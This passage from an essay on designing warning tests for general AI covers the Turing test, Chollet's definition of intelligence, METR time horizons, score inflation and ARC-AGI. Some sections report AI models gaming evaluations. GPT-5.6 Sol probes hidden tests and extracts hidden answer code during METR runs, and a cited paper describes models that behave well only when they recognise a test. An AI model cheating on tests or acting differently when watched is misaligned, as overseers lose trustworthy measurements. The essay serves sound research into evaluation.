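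Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56%, which was not clearly different from chance. Both models had detailed instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, use some slang, leave out full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. The software also delayed each message to imitate reading and typing. When the researchers told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background about the game and recent news, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%.

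For an alarm test, it matters a lot whether the credit for a pass belongs to the model or to whoever wrote its instructions. GPT-4.5 was equally capable in both conditions, but it passed comfortably with one set of instructions and, among the students, clearly failed with the other. Jones and Bergen don't think the distinction matters, since a developer could train a model to behave the same way without the instructions.

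The weaker systems' scores give another reason for doubt. GPT-4o, a modern language model, scored 21% when given only the short instructions, while ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%. A test of general ability shouldn't give these two similar scores. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right more often when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. They also did well when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A system that knows far more than any person therefore has to hide that knowledge to pass, so the test partly penalises the ability that an alarm is meant to detect.

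The researchers concluded that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is only part of this. They reject the charge that the result came from simple tricks, because the model had to seem more human than a real person who was trying just as hard. This is a fair defense of the claim that the models can impersonate people, but it doesn't show that they can do much else.

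In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote that passing the Turing test would mean human-level AI had already arrived. Few people drew that conclusion when GPT-4.5 passed. Etzioni may have had a much tougher conversation in mind. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer tests, expert interrogators and prizes for correct answers, while Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test would have the system do work tasks instead of chatting. Fooling well-prepared experts for days would be more impressive, but they would still be judging whether the system seemed human, and a very capable system might have no reason to be good at seeming human.

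### Tasks that nobody could prepare for

Chollet argues that these tests measure skill, which developers can give a machine without giving it intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would help with other things. But a program's developers can write the skill into it or provide millions of practice games. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Chollet attributes the intelligence to its programmer, because he had worked out how to solve such puzzles and put the method into the program.

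He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out some details, each task contributes the following to a system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what the preparation covered. Prior knowledge and experience count only if they are relevant to the task. The full definition averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones.

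Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.8. Both start with 0.1 of prior knowledge, but one needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 1.5. The quick learner scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2, and the slow learner scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.5. The quick learner's score is four times as high, although both perform the task equally well. If the test contains nothing new, the difficulty is zero and both systems score zero.

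Chollet accepts that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, so he also gives practical requirements. Neither the system nor its developers should know any of the test tasks beforehand. The test should control for how much practice the system has had, and developers should not be able to raise the score just by using more data. This rules out tasks for which anyone can produce endless practice material. The designer should list the knowledge the test assumes and include only knowledge that all people share, so that the test compares humans and machines fairly. Different researchers should get the same result for the same system, and success on the test should predict success at real tasks. Chollet built his ARC puzzles with these requirements in mind.

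The Winograd schemas fail several of them. Developers knew the kind of task, and one team bought 44,000 practice problems.

Chollet's requirements are probably the best available guide to avoiding a false pass, but they are hard to meet in full. Developers train language models on text about nearly every subject, so a tester can't easily tell whether a task is new to a model or control how much relevant experience the model has had. Repeating a test so that other researchers can check the result also makes its tasks less of a surprise. And nobody can show that passing correlates with general intelligence in machines until there is an agreed example of a machine that has it.

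Some people will also object that efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a system needs a thousand times more practice than a person, but its developers can provide that much for every kind of office work. It would do badly by Chollet's definition but could still put most office workers out of a job. An alarm meant to warn about AI's effects on work, or about what a system could do in the wrong hands, should go off for this system. Chollet's approach suits an alarm meant to warn of systems that can cope with situations their developers never thought of.

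### A battery of abilities

The designer can also test many abilities at once. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a scale of ten abilities, each worth ten points, so a shortcut for one kind of question adds little to the total score.

A total score can still mislead. A system that, like GPT-5, couldn't store new long-term memories could still score 90% if it were perfect at everything else. Its score might suggest that it was close to AGI, even though a worker who forgot each day's events overnight would struggle in most jobs. An alarm could instead require a minimum score on every ability, but then it wouldn't go off until the weakest ability reached its minimum. By that time, the system might long have been dangerous in other ways.

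Chollet explains that batteries of tests work for people partly because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists can therefore use a few dozen questions to learn a lot about abilities the battery doesn't cover. People also don't normally practise for intelligence tests. A machine, however, can score very well in one area and zero in another, so testers have to measure each ability directly. Its developers can also prepare it for every part of a battery they know about.

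Chollet concludes that adding more known tasks to a test doesn't change what kind of test it is. One of his examples is GLUE, a battery of language tasks that included Winograd schemas. Developers worked on the schemas along with the other tasks. Preparing specially for a battery takes more work than preparing for a single task, but developers can still do it if they see the tasks in advance.

### Milestones on the way

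A set of tests that covers everything people can do gives little warning of general intelligence. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) suggest looking for early abilities that would make many later ones possible. They call these early abilities canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

Their method begins by asking experts what current systems lack. They advise against asking machine learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because that is outside those researchers' expertise. They recommend asking them about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities they think machines lack. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it,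 or if it is a bottleneck that developers can't get around.

To illustrate this, Cremer and Whittlestone took interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience. They were looking for early signs of a system that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work, and they picked out three canaries:

- the ability to break what the system perceives into separate, abstract parts that it can recombine, which they thought might underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning
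- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned
- the ability to reason about things it can't see, such as quantities or other people's intentions.

They drew the arrows themselves, without the experts, and describe the map as far from definitive. None of the three is a test yet. Someone would still have to decide what a system must do to show flexible memory. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories suggests that AI still lacked flexible memory in 2025, although Hendrycks and colleagues may have been measuring something slightly different.

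The map also depends on machines acquiring abilities in roughly the order that experts expect. The Winograd schemas are a reason for caution, because their designers wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same underlying ability as a person to solve them. Language models now write grammatical prose, but they may not have the kind of representations that Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind, in which case the alarm would not have gone off.

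A canary could also come too late. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some milestones might lead to very rapid progress on the rest. They also worry that a good map would show developers what to work on next. They would accept a fairly low standard for calling something a canary, because watching a few unimportant milestones is better than missing an important one. That standard makes sense if the response is to watch more closely or start a public discussion, but much less sense if the response is to halt a company's work.

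### Etzioni's list

Etzioni, who is sceptical about AI risk, published a simpler list of canaries in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. The first was AI that formulates its own learning problems, just as someone who wants to drive decides to take lessons and then works on parallel parking. He also named self-driving cars with human-level skill and AI doctors that can do the whole job, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues. The fourth was a limited Turing test, in which a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa would hold a substantial conversation on a rich topic.

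As an example of how far off that was, he said he had told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa didn't know. But a language model had scored 90.1% on the Winograd schemas in November 2019, so the best research systems had already overcome that particular weakness. Someone who judges progress by consumer products may not learn that AI has passed a test until long after it happened.

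Etzioni said that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI should not be allowed to do. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a LessWrong post, agreed that several of the canaries would be good signs that human-level AI was close, but objected to them for that reason. It argued that a system that could do everything a doctor does would need so many different abilities that it would already be close to AGI. The post argued against waiting, as Yudkowsky did, and compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund disease control until an epidemic has begun.

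The self-driving car has a different weakness, which is that a company can spend years on driving alone, using special sensors, detailed maps and enormous amounts of driving data. Driving is difficult and dangerous, but a car that drove as well as a person could still be useless at everything else. Etzioni himself dismissed victories in games because human engineers had done most of the work of setting up the problem, and the same objection seems to apply to cars.

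### Can any task resist special means?

Hofstadter's warning about pronouns applies to any task that people announce in advance. Engineers can study the task, collect examples and build a system that does little else. Chollet goes further, arguing that skill at a task can show intelligence only if the task consists of learning a broad range of new skills.

Machines tend to manage overrated tasks first, as Yudkowsky points out, which makes choosing a task even harder. Suppose experts name ten tasks they think need general intelligence, and they are right about nine. The tenth has a shortcut, so machines will probably manage it first, and an alarm that goes off at the first pass will probably be false. Requiring one system to pass several unrelated tasks would protect against this, provided that nobody had prepared it for each of them separately.

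The best reply to the objection is that developers can use special means only if they know what to prepare for. Testers can wait until a system is finished, choose the tasks then, and allow no changes before the test. The designer sets a procedure for choosing tasks, so no particular task has to resist years of preparation. The Winograd designers wanted something like this but had no way to enforce it. They saw no point in training a program on schemas, because the challenge was for programs that were already said to understand pronouns in general.

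Surprise doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen something similar to almost any task a tester can think of. A system with a special method for nearly everything seems general enough if the aim is to predict its effect on ordinary office work. But it would probably fail on a really new problem, so it might be of little use for research.

Testers can also look at how a system reaches its answers. In 2013 several researchers suggested that systems should have to explain their choices on the Winograd schemas, but the designers decided against it because they had no clear way of marking explanations. Kocijan and colleagues now think that a good test of common sense may have to give up easy marking. They suggest having a system answer open questions about a long document, carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions, or respond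 to a person who keeps probing its understanding. This would bring back the human judges that Levesque wanted to avoid, but the judges would be specialists deciding whether an answer was correct, which is a better question for a judge than whether it sounded human.

A designer could combine these ideas. Specialists in different fields would each write a few unfamiliar tasks, covering a range of abilities and including some that look like early milestones. Once a developer had finished a system, the testers would draw several tasks at random, run them on the system without modifying it, and have the specialists question it about its answers. This would be slow and expensive, and each task could probably be used only once. These drawbacks might be acceptable because an alarm test is run so rarely.

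## Setting the threshold and working out what a pass would show

Even with well-chosen tasks, an alarm test will sometimes give the wrong result. A system may pass without having general ability (a false pass) or fail despite having it (a missed pass). How much a result should change people's minds depends on how common these errors are and on how likely people thought it was before the test that the system had general ability.

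### What a pass does to the probability

Suppose, for illustration, that experts think a new system has a 10% chance of being generally capable, and that a capable system would pass the test 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be capable, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 incapable systems, 180 would pass. Only 90 of the 270 passes, or about 33%, would come from capable systems, so a system that passed would still be more likely to be incapable than capable. Of the 730 systems that failed, 10 would be capable, so a fail would lower the probability to about 1.4%.

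The general formula is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory:

P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(pass)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". P(pass) includes passes by both kinds of system, so here it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27. The answer is 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or 33%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A pass is 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 times as likely if the system is capable as if it isn't, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by 4.5 gives 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2. The table shows how the result changes with the error rates, always starting from a 10% probability that the system is capable.

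| Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 2% | 77% | 4.3% |

If capable systems pass only half the time, a system that fails still has a 6.5% chance of being capable, so a fail should not reassure anyone much. Cutting false passes from 20% to 2% makes a pass much stronger evidence of capability but hardly changes the chance that a system that fails is capable. The last row shows what might happen if the designer raised the pass mark. Fewer incapable systems would pass, but fewer capable ones would too.

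People who agree about the error rates can still disagree after a pass. With the rates in the first row, a pass should move someone who started at 1% to about 4%, and someone who started at 50% to 82%. A test meant to convince sceptics therefore needs a much higher likelihood ratio than one meant for people who are already worried. Moving someone from 10% to 90% requires a ratio of 81. If capable systems pass 90% of the time, the false-pass rate can be no higher than about 1.1%.

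A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Two passes with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 each would raise a prior probability of 10% to 69%. But if the same shortcut gets a system through both tests, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

The error rates are hard to measure. Nobody has an undisputed AGI to try the test on, so testers can't find out how often a capable system would pass. They can give the tasks to skilled people as a rough substitute, although a machine may struggle with things that people find easy. The false-pass rate is easier to check, because testers can run the test on systems that everyone agrees are not generally intelligent. But if 20 such systems all failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Newer systems may find ways to pass that older ones didn't, and the rate is also likely to rise if the test becomes public and developers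 prepare for it.

### Errors in running the test

Elicitation is the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can. When testers do this poorly, a system can fail a test it is able to pass. In *Declare and Justify*, a paper on using tests of dangerous abilities in regulation, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn that testers who fail to bring out a system's full abilities may wrongly conclude that it can't do something. The wording of the instructions can make a large difference, as it did when GPT-4.5 took the Turing test.

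Tools and computing power matter too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of results from the non-profit testing organisation METR, describes how METR tests a model. The testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on how much text it can process, and afterwards check whether those limits were too tight. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the equipment breaks or the tasks need fixing.

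If each task is run several times, the test's designers have to decide how many successes to require. A system with a one-in-six chance of solving a task will succeed at least once in six attempts about two-thirds of the time. One success may be enough for an alarm about misuse, because a criminal can keep trying. An alarm about AI replacing workers should probably require the system to succeed most of the time.

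Safety features can also hide an ability. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, describes GDPx, a test of long work tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, came first with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis said that safety filters had lowered both scores. When it left out the three fields where the filters operated, GPT-6 Astra came first. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers a version of the model without safety training, which would partly solve this problem.

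Outside testers often have little time as well. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, tested its abilities on five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. A longer evaluation might have found more, so a fail after such a short test should lower the probability less than a fail after months of work.

Cheating usually causes the opposite error, because a system that finds the answers or exploits a fault in the marking may pass without having the ability. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can invalidate a calculation based on Bayes' rule. The example starts with a 50% chance that a coding assistant has harmful aims, and assumes that such an assistant would misbehave at random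 in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the probability that it has harmful aims falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a harmful assistant always behaves well in tests, a clean record is equally likely either way, and the probability should stay at 50%.

### METR's time horizon

A designer can set the threshold on METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model works. METR says AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

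To measure it, METR pays specialists to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It uses the geometric mean, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The testers run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

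Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one. Real results are less smooth than the formula suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

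*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

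The measure becomes much less certain for long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the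 tests useful.

In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then really be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37.

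Fithian (2026) tested whether longer tasks are steadily harder for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the best models' recent progress includes some of the 2-to-30-minute range, extrapolating the trend may make later doublings look easier than they will be.

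METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour job. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. Task lengths are based on how long people new to a project take, which is longer than someone who already knows it would need. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so a long horizon in software would be weak evidence of general intelligence on its own.

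Figures from inside AI companies suggest how large the difference could be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's AI agents without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The October rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

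Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. After adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible requests, he estimates that its systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure for Google is nine minutes. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the lengths he gets by converting scores on a general capability index into time horizons. The exact multiples depend on that conversion, and part of the gap arises because experts who know a project work faster than METR's newcomers. But he is probably right that a threshold set in METR's hours would be reached well before AI could do real work of the same length. That delay may be shorter than the multiples suggest, because OpenAI's success rates also rose quickly.

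### How long is GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon?

Whether a system crosses a threshold can depend on a single marking rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its early submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

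METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gave the model an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is close to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

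An alarm set at 16 hours would not have gone off under the first rule, but would have under the other two. None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could cause a missed pass. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Throwing the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The designer should choose a rule before the test and, where possible, have the testers fix the fault and run the task again. METR thinks that the exact wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the testers should settle the wording in advance too.

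METR concluded from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This was a sensible way to handle a poor measurement. But an alarm test needs to detect a system that is ahead of the trend, so testers can't safely dismiss a result just because it is surprising.

### How much lead time is left

An alarm meant to go off before AGI arrives has to detect an earlier level of ability. If abilities grow by regular doublings, a simple formula gives the lead time:

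lead time = doubling time × log₂(feared level ÷ threshold)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. Suppose the alarm goes off at a horizon of 16 hours, and the feared level is one working month, or 167 hours. The second is 10.4 times the first, which is about 3.4 doublings. The table also shows two later thresholds.

| Threshold | Doublings left | If one takes 89 days | If one takes four months | If one takes seven months |
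|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 80 hours | 1.1 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |

The example only illustrates the calculation. Nobody has shown that a system with a 167-hour horizon on software tasks would be AGI. Also, everything beyond the first threshold lies in the range where METR called its measurements unreliable.

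A missed pass uses up lead time. If testers reported a horizon of 11.3 hours for a system whose true horizon was 40 hours, they would think the alarm was half a doubling away when it should already have gone off. At 89 days per doubling, about six months would be left before systems reached the feared level. Testing delays also shorten the warning. If testers run the alarm test every three months and take two weeks to complete it, a ten-month warning can shrink to a little over six months before anyone hears about it. It shrinks further if a developer uses a new model internally for months before letting outsiders test it.

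Progress could also speed up after the alarm. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. On the company's index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in the company's research, but considered that figure very uncertain. If the same speed-up applied to time horizons, the 14 months in the table would become about seven. That is a guess, because the index doesn't measure time horizons and covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

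Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can rely on a gap between warning signs and danger. Testers would have to know that the warning sign always appears before the dangerous ability, that the gap is long enough, and that they test often enough to catch the warning sign in time. But two abilities might appear together because both depend on something else, or a system might gain several in one jump. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can currently justify these assumptions, and they argue that unless developers can, regulators should not accept a system's failure on the test as evidence that it is safe.

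The strictest version of their proposal would stop development of a high-risk system unless the assumptions behind its tests were very likely to hold. That would halt a lot of work on systems that might turn out to be harmless. For an alarm test, their argument is at least a good reason not to treat the time until a predicted date as time to spare.

### An early or a late threshold

An early threshold gives people more time to respond, but more of its alarms will be false because more systems can reach it without going on to become dangerous. A late threshold makes an alarm easier to believe, but people may not have time to do much about it. The chance of at least one false alarm also rises as testers check more systems. If five incapable systems each have a 20% chance of a false pass and the errors are independent, that chance is 67%. With a false-pass rate of 2%, it is about 10%.

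One way to choose a threshold is to work backwards from the time needed to respond. Suppose the precautions would take a year and the feared level is again 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the threshold could be as high as about 51 hours. It would have to be about 21 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 10 hours if it doubles every 89 days. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is already above the last of these thresholds. Someone who isn't sure which trend will continue should plan for one of the faster ones if being late would be much worse than being early.

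How much worse depends on what the precaution costs. If it costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and would entirely prevent the harm, it is worth taking whenever

probability of danger > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

A pass that leaves a 33% probability therefore justifies any precaution that costs less than a third of the loss it would prevent. Even the 1.4% probability that remains after a fail can justify an inexpensive precaution. In practice, the probability needed is higher, because precautions rarely work perfectly and false alarms reduce trust.

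Different precautions can therefore have different thresholds. Closer monitoring or extra security is a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so it could start at a low score, perhaps after a single pass. Halting a company's work should require a higher score and a second test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Barnett and Thiergart mention a similar arrangement, in which developers must proceed with extreme caution after crossing a "yellow line" and stop at a "red line". The two lines need to be far enough apart for testers to run the second test before a system becomes dangerous. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, even a fourfold difference between the lines would give them only about six months.

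## How a published test becomes a target

Developers have reasons to prepare for any alarm test that people respect, and their preparation raises the test's false-pass rate. They usually prepare in small steps, most of which seem reasonable to the people taking them.

### From recognition to a high score

First, journalists, customers and researchers start using the test to compare systems, which makes a high score valuable. A company at the top of a leaderboard finds it easier to win customers and sometimes to hire engineers and researchers, according to the Fortune report *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Investors also look at the scores, and OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027.

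Developers then look for ways to raise the score. They can choose training data that resembles the test, generate practice tasks, or build a harness that suits the test. Any of these may take less work than making the system more capable in general. Contamination also becomes more likely as people post solutions and similar questions online.

When the model is ready, the developer runs the test several times and announces the best result. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy discussed "benchmaxxing" with Forlini, in which a company re-runs a test under different conditions to get the highest score it can.

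Forlini found that OpenAI changed several scores after it published the post. GPT-6 Astra's reported rate of made-up answers, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the changes favoured a competitor, and OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run, so this isn't clear evidence of benchmaxxing. The case of Meta's Llama 4 looks worse. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of the model instead of the one it released. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

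After all this, the score has usually risen faster than the ability, even if everyone involved has been honest.

### Leaked answers, practice and selection

A held-out test set guards against leaked answers, but a developer can still train a model on similar tasks or choose between models by their scores on the set.

Choosing models by their test scores can mislead people even when no model has seen anything like the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all equally able, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 5.6 points above its true level. If the developer keeps that version, makes 20 variations of it and tests them on the same items, some of the next gain will also come from luck with those items. This can happen even if the developer sees only the scores and never the questions.

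The effect on a pass-or-fail test can be larger. If an incapable system has a 20% chance of passing, reporting only the best of five independent attempts raises that chance to 67%. Testing five such systems once each gives the same chance that at least one passes.

| How the score rises | What the developer needs | Does a held-out set prevent it? | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
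| Leaked answers | The test items | Yes, while they stay secret | The model can recite questions or answers |
| Practice on similar tasks | Knowledge of the kind of task | No | The model gains much less on a different test of the same ability |
| Choosing models by score | Repeated access to scores | No | The score drops on new items of the same kind |

### What targeting does to the evidence

Training for the test also weakens the evidence from a pass. In the earlier illustration, 90% of capable systems and 20% of incapable ones pass, and a pass raises the probability that a system is capable from 10% to 33%. If such training raises the pass rate among incapable systems to 70%, then out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 capable ones and 630 of the 900 incapable ones would pass. Only 90 of the 720 passes would come from capable systems, so a pass would raise the probability from 10% to just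 12.5%.

If the designer instead cut the false-pass rate to 5%, only 45 incapable systems would pass, and a system that passed would have a 67% chance of being capable.

| False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 12.5% |

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has targeted the test. If they put the chance at 50%, the average false-pass rate is 45%, and a pass leaves a probability of about 18%. A pass should also raise their estimate of the chance that the developer targeted the test from 50% to about 73%, because targeted systems pass 72% of the time in this example and the others 27%.

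The rates are invented, and nobody has measured how much targeting raises the false-pass rate of a test for general intelligence. The history of ARC-AGI gives some idea of how quickly scores can rise and how hard it is to work out why.

### ARC-AGI-1 and its prize

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles, published in 2019, around his requirements for a fair test of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every enclosed shape", and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the latest version, people take about 30 seconds per puzzle and need only basic ideas about objects and shapes.

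Anyone can see the public puzzles. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the questions will leak. It guards a fully private set more closely and uses it for contests.

The makers of ARC-AGI-1 openly treated it as a target and offered prizes for high scores. The first contest, in 2020, had a $20,000 prize pool and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of steps its developers had written by hand. The 2024 contest had more than $1 million in prizes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that the contest was meant to drive progress towards AGI by "reaching a target benchmark score of 85%". The best score on the private set rose that year from 33% to 55.5%.

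In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. That was allowed, since ARC Prize had published them for training and the semi-private puzzles were different. But it made the result harder to compare with that of a person seeing the puzzles for the first time.

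The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium effort setting. It was a different model, so the gap doesn't show how much the practice puzzles had helped.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts o3's result as a success for the test, claiming that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of models that could reason through unfamiliar problems. This is the test makers' own account, but such models did become very useful for programming. Someone who became more worried in December 2024 had good reason to, although they couldn't tell from the score how close AGI was.

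### ARC-AGI-2 and the colour green

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Many of its puzzles require several steps or several rules at once, and people take about five minutes to solve each one. ARC Prize first tried the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure that humans could solve every one. A month after the release, o3 scored 3% at its medium setting, compared with about 60% for the average person.

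A team from the chip maker Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24%, using a small model and computer-generated practice puzzles. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the Anthropic model of that name scored 90.4% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The best commercial models had gone from about 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in 15 months.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that ARC Prize kept the old puzzle format because researchers knew it and could go on using their tools. Practice material for the old test was therefore probably still useful for the new one.

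The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could produce practice puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, has a program check the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. This can produce millions of puzzles, and eventually almost any secret puzzle will resemble one the model has practised on, so the model no longer has to work out much for itself.

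ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. But in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC Prize uses for those numbers.

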